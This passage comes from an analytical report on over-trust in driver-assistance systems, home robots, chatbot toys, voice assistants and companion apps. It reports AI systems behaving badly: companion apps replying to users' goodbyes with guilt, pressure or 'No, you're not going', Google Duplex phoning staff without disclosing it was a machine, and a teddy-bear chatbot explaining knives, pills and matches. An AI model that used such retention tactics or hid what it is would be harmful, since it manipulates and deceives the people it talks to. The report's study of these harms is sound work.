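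NHTSA gives two examples from 2023. In July, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path in a fatal crash that closely resembled the one near Williston seven years earlier. In March, a Model Y in North Carolina hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the tractor-trailer in time to avoid it, and could have avoided hitting the child or at least made the crash less severe.

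These figures do not show where the drivers were looking. Some may have been watching the hazard and waiting for the car to act, as in the Volvo experiment, but that explanation is less convincing when the hazard was in view for ten seconds.

All the drivers had met Tesla's own test of attention. NHTSA reports that they crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

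### The gap between expectation and ability

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, attributes the crashes to a mismatch: Autopilot encouraged confidence by being easy to switch on and taking over much of the driving, but it did little to keep drivers attentive. The agency found that this had produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, and in many others that caused serious injuries.

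These crashes are the clearest recorded harm from over-trust in a consumer machine, though the evidence of what drivers expected is weaker than the evidence of what the car could do. Investigators could test the car's abilities and examine what each driver did, but they had to infer the drivers' expectations from the comparison with other makes, the judgement of human-factors specialists and published research. The surveys and naming experiments support that inference for drivers in general, but they can't establish what any one of these drivers believed.

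The comparison with other makes led NHTSA to call Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot resisted manual steering and, unlike the other systems the agency tested, did not resume lane centering by itself afterwards, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in driving. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust the system too much, whereas competitors generally used words such as "assist" or "team". In 2017 the agency had treated concerns about the name as outside its investigation. These arguments about Autopilot's design and Tesla's description of it later came before the jury that reached the Benavides verdict on a 2019 crash, and before a state regulator in a California case about Tesla's marketing.

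### The recall and the doubts about it

NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* calls the recall voluntary and says that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Digital Trends reports that Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis.

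The update made warnings more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks, and it suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

On the day NHTSA closed the original investigation, it opened another to find out whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update that fell into the same three groups, none with a reported injury. It also notes that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had made other changes that seemed to address the same problems, and the agency wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

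PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA tested the updated cars with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The test concerned only drivers the camera could not see, but those include anyone who deliberately covers it.

The remedy did not prevent every such crash, as the 20 crashes after the recall show, but it is unclear how many it did prevent. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the three groups in the last year of the original investigation, or about 18 a month, compared with 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or about four a month. These rates are hard to compare because Tesla sent out the update gradually and reports can arrive late. For example, Tesla did not report one fatal Full Self-Driving crash of November 2023 until the following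 June.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars (98.8%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a very high completion rate, but it measures only delivery. The inquiry into whether the remedy works had opened two and a half years before October 2026, and a Digital Trends timeline published that month gives no outcome for it.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

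Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on certain roads and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. NHTSA opened an inquiry that April. In January 2025, it raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the second and more serious stage of a defect investigation, covering 129,222 cars.

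The agency reported that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects first detected when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more. This was meant to prevent sudden braking for objects that are not there, which can itself cause a crash. But a driver who has watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months could easily assume it would also stop for a broken-down car.

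The danger is therefore not limited to Tesla, and replacing a steering-wheel sensor with a camera does not remove it, as the Volvo experiment had suggested. NHTSA's more specific criticism of Tesla was its finding that Autopilot combined extensive control with weaker checks on the driver than competing systems used. Two BlueCruise crashes do not contradict that finding.

### What drivers learn from attention reminders

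Crash files cover only drivers who crashed, so researchers have put cameras in cars and recorded volunteers for weeks to see how people normally use these systems.

In one such study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ten volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system for a month. By the end they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. This fits the example of the invented commuter, but ten people are too few to show how common the pattern is.

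In 2024, IIHS published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received nearly 4,000 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Over time, initial warnings became about a quarter more frequent, while the more urgent warnings that follow if a driver doesn't respond fell by almost two-thirds. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and how to pass the attention check by nudging the wheel.

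Drivers answered the reminders sooner, which was an improvement by one measure, but they also needed more of them. This suggests that they were using the first warning as a cue to touch the wheel and then returning to whatever they had been doing. This may help explain how the drivers in NHTSA's crash files could satisfy Tesla's monitoring and still fail to react to a lorry.

Cameras are harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel, but they can also fail. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to Digital Trends, the owner's manual says this monitoring does not work when something covers the camera, in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses apparently asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia, with two children in the car. Other reports describe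 owners fooling the camera with plastic doll heads. These drivers know they are supposed to watch the road, so another reminder would achieve little.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also contradicted the manual. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state.

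### Full Self-Driving at red lights and in fog

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation left Full Self-Driving (FSD) largely unexamined because the agency set aside the 75 crashes involving FSD Beta. NHTSA has since opened separate inquiries into FSD.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (7 October 2025) covers about 2.88 million cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. NHTSA learned of most of the incidents from complaints, but it learned of most of the crashes from manufacturer or media reports.

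In six of the crashes, cars drove into a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles, in at least some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. Other reports described cars moving into oncoming lanes, turning the wrong way into a road despite signs, or going straight from a turn-only lane.

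The agency is asking whether such manoeuvres happen too suddenly for a driver to supervise them. In the frontal Autopilot crashes, drivers often had five seconds or more to react. A driver waiting at a red light has much less time if the car pulls out into crossing traffic, and may be too late even when paying full attention. Past experience could make this worse, because a driver whose car has waited properly at hundreds of red lights has little reason to keep a foot over the brake.

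If the investigators find that attentive drivers could not have intervened, over-trust would not fully explain these crashes. Tesla would have given drivers a supervisory task they could not reliably perform.

The second inquiry concerns how Tesla's system handles glare, fog and dust. The system relies only on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. One of them killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

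On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and it planned to analyse six more incidents. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. A review of Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

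Failure without warning is particularly harmful to calibrated trust. A driver who knows that the car's sensors work poorly in fog can supervise more closely, but if the car gives no warning, he may take that as evidence that the sensors are working.

Tesla began work on a better version of the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to NHTSA's closing document for the first stage, Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) made a stronger claim, that Tesla had said the three would not have occurred with the update, which would still leave six. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

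Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an engineering analysis can end with no finding of a defect or with a recall. Outsiders can learn little from the public file in the meantime, because nearly all of its 55 documents were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

Neither inquiry appears to have reached a final finding by late 2026, and reports of crashes have continued. On 13 October, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in federal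 records. Such entries establish that someone died and that the company reported a system as engaged, but not that the system or the driver's trust in it caused the crash.

### Why a number of crashes is not a crash rate

NHTSA linked 13 fatal crashes to Autopilot, while its BlueCruise inquiry began with two. The Autopilot recall covered about 2.03 million cars and the BlueCruise inquiry about 129,000, which gives 0.6 fatal crashes per 100,000 cars for Autopilot and 1.5 for BlueCruise. By this measure BlueCruise looks more than twice as dangerous, despite having far fewer fatal crashes in total.

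Neither comparison is fair, mainly because neither accounts for how many miles people drove with the system on. Parked cars are counted even though they add no risk. The Autopilot crashes also accumulated over more than five years, and Ford's figure is based on only two BlueCruise crashes, so one fewer would have halved it.

Suppose, for illustration, that drivers covered 5 billion miles on Autopilot during the investigation. Thirteen fatal crashes would then be one every 385 million miles, compared with one every 77 million if they covered only 1 billion. The United States has roughly one road death every 80 million miles driven, so the same 13 crashes could make Autopilot look very safe or average, depending on the mileage.

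The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA found that Tesla does not learn of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one, because a car may have no mobile signal or the crash may damage its antenna. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or other explosive safety devices, such as seat-belt tensioners, but airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes police reported in 2021.

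### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

That 18% matters for a claim Tesla made while seeking approval for Full Self-Driving in Europe. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* reports that a Tesla manager claimed, in a presentation sent to Swedish regulators in April 2026, that Teslas using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. According to Reuters, for its own cars Tesla had counted only crashes in which airbags deployed, but it included far less severe crashes in the national figure.

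A group of cars can look much safer than another if only its airbag crashes are counted while all of the other group's crashes are. Suppose two equally safe groups each travel 100 million miles and have 200 crashes, of which 36 (18%) deploy airbags. Counting all 200 crashes for the first group gives one every 500,000 miles, while counting only the 36 for the second gives one every 2.8 million. The second group then appears 5.6 times as safe.

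Dividing Tesla's sevenfold advantage by 5.6 reduces it to about 1.3. The tenfold advantage that Musk and other executives have claimed would shrink to about 1.8. This correction is rough, and it would be too large if Tesla also counted crashes that set off other safety devices but no airbag. Reuters found that the comparison also favours Tesla because the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many newer safety features.

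Tesla's comparison cannot establish whether Full Self-Driving is safer than ordinary driving, or by how much, but none of this shows that it is more dangerous. Even a fair comparison would measure the system together with the person supervising it. A low crash rate might be largely due to attentive drivers, so it would not justify becoming less attentive.

The presentation also claimed that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. Researchers told Reuters that this figure assumed Teslas using the system would replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight lorries and motorcycles, and that each Tesla would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

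Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. The Dutch regulator RDW, which had approved the system that April, said it had carried out its own tests and did not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. It did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures. The Swedish agency said it would look beyond headline figures.

Several Tesla owners also cited the company's safety report when they wrote to Norwegian regulators, and one said the technology could reduce accidents by up to 90%. They were relying on a published number that, as the commuter example showed, they could hardly have checked against their own driving.

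Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a watchdog group, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university to check independently. U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the crash data behind them, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. They also urged the agency to strengthen its reporting requirements for driver-assistance systems.

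## Incidents with robots and robotic toys in the home

Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but no comparable system collects cases in which a home robot misled its owner. Most known cases come from journalists, security researchers and consumer groups. In most of them, the owner was wrong about whether the robot was watching, who was controlling it, how long it would last, or whether it was safe to leave with a child.

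### Test images from Roomba vacuums

In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled pictures that experimental Roomba vacuums had taken inside people's homes. The maker, iRobot, used such labels to teach its robots to recognise objects. The workers shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet. Journalists revealed the leak in December 2022. Nearly a dozen people who had tested iRobot's vacuums then came forward to complain, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

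The testers knew that the robot had a camera, and one remembered a prominent sticker on it about video recording. Many were mistaken about who would see the images. Six testers shared similar versions of an agreement in which iRobot asked to use their images for "machine learning and object detection". iRobot did not mention there that this involves people looking at the images and labeling what is in them. One tester who worked in IT had understood this anyway. Another had expected people to look at the images only when the software failed, and several did not know that their data would go overseas.

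iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. A spokesman said that tests involving labelling had their own specific terms. The company also ended its contract with Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, and said it had notified the people in the 15 images.

The leak was a security failure, since iRobot had promised that its contractors would keep the data confidential. Better security would have protected the woman in the bathroom, but the testers would still have had a false impression of who was looking at their homes, because that impression came from the wording of the agreement.

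The harm to the people in the pictures is documented. MIT Technology Review thinks other images probably leaked too, but there is no evidence that pictures from vacuums sold to customers were among them. The testers who complained chose to come forward, so their number does not show how common the misunderstanding was.

### Vacuums that strangers could control

On 24 May 2024, Minnesota lawyer Daniel Swenson was watching television when his Ecovacs Deebot X2 began to make noises like a broken radio signal. The app showed that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. Swenson changed the password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his family. On the same day, someone used another X2 to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles. ABC News in Australia reported the attacks that October, according to Android Authority's *Hackers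 turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* adds a third case five days later in El Paso, where the owners had to unplug the vacuum to stop the slurs.

The Ecovacs app asked for a four-digit PIN as well as the account password before showing video, which gave owners a reason to think that the camera was locked. But Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* explains that the company's server did not check the PIN, so anyone who had got into an account and knew how to bypass the app's check could watch without it. Two security researchers, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, had warned Ecovacs about this before they made it public in December 2023.

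Ecovacs told ABC that it had resolved the PIN problem, but Giese called the fix insufficient. The company also said it had no evidence that anyone had obtained passwords by breaching its systems. But it had noticed about 90 times the usual number of login attempts, all from one device, and had blocked the address. Someone may have been trying passwords stolen from other websites. Gizmodo suggested that Swenson may have reused a password but could not confirm it.

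The following January, the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a list of flaws in the company's products, *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025). One flaw was of the same type as the PIN problem, with checks done only on the user's side. According to CISA, Ecovacs fixed it in a version of its cloud service dated 17 December 2024, two months after the company's assurance to ABC.

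Ecovacs robots also play a recording to tell people that the camera is on. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-52328 Detail*, an attacker with access to the robot's files could delete or change this recording, so people might not know the camera is on. CISA listed no fix for this flaw.

The hijackings were security failures, but the PIN and the recorded warning made their effect worse by giving owners who relied on them a specific but unsound reason to believe that nobody was watching. Without these features, an owner might have turned the vacuum to face the wall. This false assurance counts as deception in the broad sense, but if deception requires intent, only the hackers could have deceived anyone.

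The heise online article *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* describes allegations that Ecovacs used data from its vacuums to train its AI, including recordings that users had deleted. American regulators made a similar complaint about children's Alexa recordings. If the allegation against Ecovacs is true, a stronger password would not have prevented this, because the company was keeping the recordings.

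A larger security failure became public in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used an AI coding assistant to work out how his DJI Romo vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, so that he could steer it with a PlayStation controller. He extracted a token, a digital key meant to prove that he owned his vacuum. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, switched on their microphones and made floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw.

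Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reproduces an 11 February post stating that DJI had fixed the flaw and that it had affected more than 10,000 robots. Nobody has documented harm to their owners. On this evidence, the hijacking of three Ecovacs vacuums is the more serious case, although the DJI flaw exposed thousands of times as many homes.

### The doll that Germany banned

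My Friend Cayla looked like an ordinary doll but could answer questions. According to Snopes (2017), it had a microphone and used a Bluetooth app to exchange data with an outside speech-recognition company. The Norwegian Consumer Council criticised the doll in research published in December 2016 (BEUC, *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*, 2017). Germany's telecommunications regulator banned it in February 2017.

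German law prohibits objects that pass for something else and are particularly suitable for recording people without their noticing. The prohibition applies whether or not the maker intended to spy on anyone. When it announced the ban, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), warned that the doll could transmit what a child or other people said without the parents' knowledge. It also warned that people nearby could listen in if the manufacturer had not protected the Bluetooth connection.

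A manufacturer could fix the Bluetooth weakness with better security. The other problem comes from putting a connected microphone inside a doll. Parents could work out that a doll that answers questions must hear them, but nothing about its appearance suggests that it sends what it hears to a company. This is closer to what Danaher calls betrayal than the hijacked vacuums are.

The regulator described no case of someone using Cayla to spy, so the ban responded to a predicted harm. The toy's distributor, Vivid, had said that the known hacks were isolated and the work of specialists. Its statement addressed the concern about strangers nearby but not the concern about what the doll transmitted in normal use.

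The German authorities told parents to destroy the doll, but the Bundesnetzagentur planned no action against parents and did not ask shops for buyers' names. *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017), by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that shops across Europe withdrew the doll and offered refunds, but BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, expected buyers to struggle to get compensation. EPIC had also complained about the doll to the US Federal Trade Commission.

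### Robots with a human operator

At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla staff had remotely controlled some of their actions. Elon Musk had introduced the robots without explaining this, although at least one robot told a guest who asked that a human was assisting it. In January 2024, Musk had posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, then added that it could not yet do this autonomously.

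Guests who didn't ask could easily have left with a false idea of what the robots could do. But they relied on the robots for little more than a drink, and Tesla was not selling Optimus to households, so no household owners were relying on it. The event is a clear case of remote operation that people could mistake for autonomy, with no recorded harm to users.

The robotics company 1X was more open about NEO, a humanoid robot for housework that it began offering for $20,000 in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it before the launch and found that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did for her. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told her that early buyers would have to let operators see into their homes because the company needed the data to improve the robot. Owners would be able to approve sessions and put parts of the home off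 limits, and lights on the robot would show when an operator was in control.

Disclosure means that a buyer who has understood all this is not deceived about who is doing the housework. It gives less protection to her children or a visiting plumber, who have agreed to nothing and may not know what the lights mean. The wording also matters a great deal. The Roomba testers had consented to their data being used for machine learning, but many did not realise what people would see.

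Disclosure may not prevent over-trust either. An owner who knows that an operator sometimes helps still has to work out how good the robot is without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator does nine chores out of ten and spoils 1% of them, while the software does the rest and spoils 10%. The owner sees 1.9% of chores go wrong. If the company then withdraws the operator, the failure rate rises to 10%, although the robot looks the same. She would have trusted the robot largely because of the operator's work. To avoid this, the company would have to tell her which chores the software had done alone and how often they had gone wrong.

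Rodney Brooks, co-founder of iRobot, considers today's humanoids too clumsy for the future Musk imagines. Lichtenberg notes that it is unclear whether Brooks would say the same of a remotely controlled robot. A good operator can make up for poor software, which is one reason a demonstration with an operator reveals little about how autonomous the robot is.

### Companion robots that stopped working

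Moxie was a small robot with an animated face, sold for $799 as a companion to help children aged about five to ten practise social skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that a funding round had collapsed and the company was closing. The robot's conversation depended on the company's servers, so Moxie would soon stop talking. Most owners could not expect a refund.

Parents posted videos of children crying at the news. To help parents explain the closure, Embodied provided a letter for children, written as if from the robot. It later released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home, and volunteers helped keep some robots working.

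The children's distress and the parents' lost money are recorded harms, though nobody has measured how long the distress lasted. It is less clear whether deception caused them. Embodied had not promised that Moxie would last for ever, and children also grieve for pets, where no deception is involved. But parents who buy a pet know that it will die, while those who bought Moxie may not have realised that an undamaged robot could stop talking because its maker had run out of money. A company that sells a robot as a friend for a child can foresee that this will matter.

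Owners of Jibo, a tabletop robot, had faced the same situation before Embodied's customers did. In 2019, the robot told them that its servers would soon shut down, thanked them for having it around, and danced. The message was true and gave owners some warning, but it also presented a business failure as a friend's farewell, which probably made it more upsetting for anyone who had grown attached to the robot.

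Compensating people when a robot stops working is easier than comforting them. A maker could set aside money to keep its servers running for a stated period, or publish the replacement software when the robot goes on sale. Either step would have given Moxie's buyers a better idea of how long they could rely on the robot.

### Chatbot toys and dangerous answers

Cayla's successors use chatbots that can talk about almost anything. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published in November 2025. The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations it also discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards worked better early in a conversation than later, so a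 short trial in a shop could have reassured a parent.

The testers were adults looking for the toy's limits, and they raised some of the subjects themselves. Their results show that Kumma could give a child dangerous instructions, but not that it had done so or how often children ask about such things. By the terms this report uses for other products, the toy's behaviour is well documented but the harm to children is predicted.

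FoloToy voluntarily suspended sales, without a regulator ordering a recall, and announced a safety audit. OpenAI cut off the company's access for breaking OpenAI's rules. About a week after the suspension, FoloToy resumed selling the bear and said it had strengthened the safeguards.

Parents had reason to expect that someone had made sure a teddy bear sold for children was suitable for them. A chatbot on a laptop does not give that impression. The impression comes from the product's form, as it did with Cayla, so a company can create it without saying anything false.

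In January 2026, *Wired* reported that two security researchers could read more than 50,000 conversations between children and toys made by Bondu by logging in to the company's website with an ordinary Google account. Bondu quickly fixed the flaw and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used it. This kind of security failure exposes more in a talking toy than in a robot vacuum, because children tell the toy far more than a vacuum can record as it drives around a room.

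### Missing cases and missing injuries

As with the car crashes, a rate cannot be calculated from these incidents, because nobody records how often home robots and robotic toys are used without a problem. Even the number of hijacked Ecovacs vacuums is unknown. Reporters are also more likely to cover a robot that shouts abuse or a child crying over Moxie than a toy that bores its owner.

Incident reports can also undercount spying, because victims may not notice it. Swenson found out about his intruder because the intruder shouted. Swenson had kept the vacuum on the same floor as the bathroom where his children showered, and he pointed out that a quieter hacker could have watched them without the family knowing. The cases on record are therefore mostly those in which the intruder wanted attention or, like Azdoufal, reported himself.

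There are almost no recorded cases of physical injury caused by over-trust in a home robot, and none of the incidents above involved such an injury. The nearest case is from South Korea in 2015, when a robot vacuum sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and emergency workers had to free her. She had trusted it to run while she slept, but she probably had not thought about the risk at all.

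This record differs from that of cars, where investigators have linked over-trust to deaths. The difference is to be expected while most home robots are light, slow and close to the ground. The good record of robot vacuums is little evidence of how safe a humanoid that can lift a pan of boiling water would be, and too few households have lived with a humanoid for long enough to show this directly.

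## Tests and incidents of voice assistants and companion apps

Voice assistants and companion apps cannot act physically, so any harm they do depends on how people respond to their words. A parent may overhear a spoken answer and step in, which rarely happens with a private chat.

### A dangerous suggestion from Alexa

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa, for a challenge. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, a challenge it had found on the web. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* quotes the reply, which named the website the challenge came from. The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, stepped in, according to The Express Tribune's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with a coin* (2021), though she said her daughter was too clever to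 try it.

The dangerous answer is documented, but any harm from it is only predicted. This is better evidence than the tests of the Kumma teddy bear in one respect, because a child received the answer in ordinary use after an innocent question.

Amazon said it corrected the error as soon as it learned of it, and that Alexa was built to give "accurate, relevant, and useful information", according to Republic World's *Amazon fixes issue after Alexa 'challenges' 10-year-old to put coin in plug*. The reply was arguably accurate, since a dare known as the penny challenge had circulated widely the year before, but it was a mistake to suggest the dare to a child. Naming the website might have made an adult suspicious, but a ten-year-old could easily assume that Alexa would not suggest anything dangerous.

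How often an assistant misleads people depends on how often it is wrong and how often they accept its wrong answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one assistant gets 10% of questions about medicines wrong and its users accept half of those answers. Another gets only 6% wrong but sounds so confident that its users accept 90% of its wrong answers. The first misleads people on 5% of questions and the second on 5.4%. A test that counted only wrong answers would rank the second assistant higher, so researchers would also need to record whether people checked the answers or acted on them.

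### Google's phone calls to a salon and a restaurant

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of a new assistant, Duplex, phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Duplex never disclosed in the recordings that it was a machine, and critics called its "ums" and "ers" "deception by design", according to Speech Technology's *Google’s Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*. Meyer (2018) describes the objections that followed in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*.

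Duplex may have deceived the staff who answered its calls. A customer who asks Duplex to book a haircut knows that software will make the call, but the person who answers the phone does not. Google (2018) said it wanted people to speak normally "without having to adapt to a machine". That aim is harmless, and the calls might not count as deception under Sorell and Draper's narrow definition. They do count under the broad definition if the staff took the voice for a person. The staff lost little, since the booking was genuine.

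Google soon promised that Duplex would ship "with disclosure built in", but did not say how this would work, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*.

Google's recorded Duplex calls may also have misled the conference audience. Android Authority's *Were those Google Duplex AI calls edited or faked?* (2018) reports doubts about the recordings, in which the employees did not name their workplaces or ask for contact details. Google did not answer questions about this. It may have cut the names for privacy, as Speech Technology points out, but any other cuts could have made Duplex seem more capable than it was.

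BGR's *Surprise* (2019) reported that humans made some of the Duplex calls. A restaurant employee who had heard about Duplex could therefore also mistake a human caller for the machine.

### How six companion apps answered 1,200 goodbyes

Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that nearly all chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this does not change how their brains respond.

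Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied manipulation as people try to leave a conversation. They first looked at how real users end conversations. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), about 11% to 20% said goodbye, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did so after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which matters to a company that earns money from the time people spend on its app.

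*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examined how PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to chat naturally and ask follow-up questions, although the abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells". After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. The replies show how the apps behaved, but people who write differently from GPT-4o might receive more or fewer manipulative ones.

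Two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, but in none from Flourish, a mental wellness app.

The average for the first five apps is 37.4% in the latest version of the paper. Some accounts give 43%, and "nearly half" still appears in the paper's discussion, but only 37.4% matches the counts for each app. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Neither average is an estimate of how many goodbyes in ordinary use get a manipulative reply, because both give every app equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

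The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The table gives an example of each tactic and each tactic's share of those replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The last two columns show how long people stayed and how many messages they sent after receiving the example in a later experiment.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Time stayed |
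|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
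| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| None (plain farewell) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |

The most common tactic, asking a question like "You're leaving already?", is also one of the mildest. A friend might ask this out of politeness, and people could reasonably disagree about whether an app that asks it is manipulating anyone. A character that grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go is harder to defend.

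It is also unclear who is responsible for these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Character.ai advertises that users create its characters, so some of the possessive replies may have come from characters that users wrote to be possessive. The paper leaves open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or the models' training, and whether designers know how common they are.

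The researchers suggest that Flourish behaves better because its makers designed it for wellbeing rather than to retain users, but one app is weak evidence for this. Advertising revenue doesn't explain the differences among the other five apps. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics in experiments. They did not test ignoring the goodbye, although Harvard Gazette reported that all six tactics worked. The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance), but the paper describes only three.

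In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion based on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie replied with one of the five tactics or a plain farewell. Participants could click a prominent button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. They earned a little extra for staying but did not know this beforehand.

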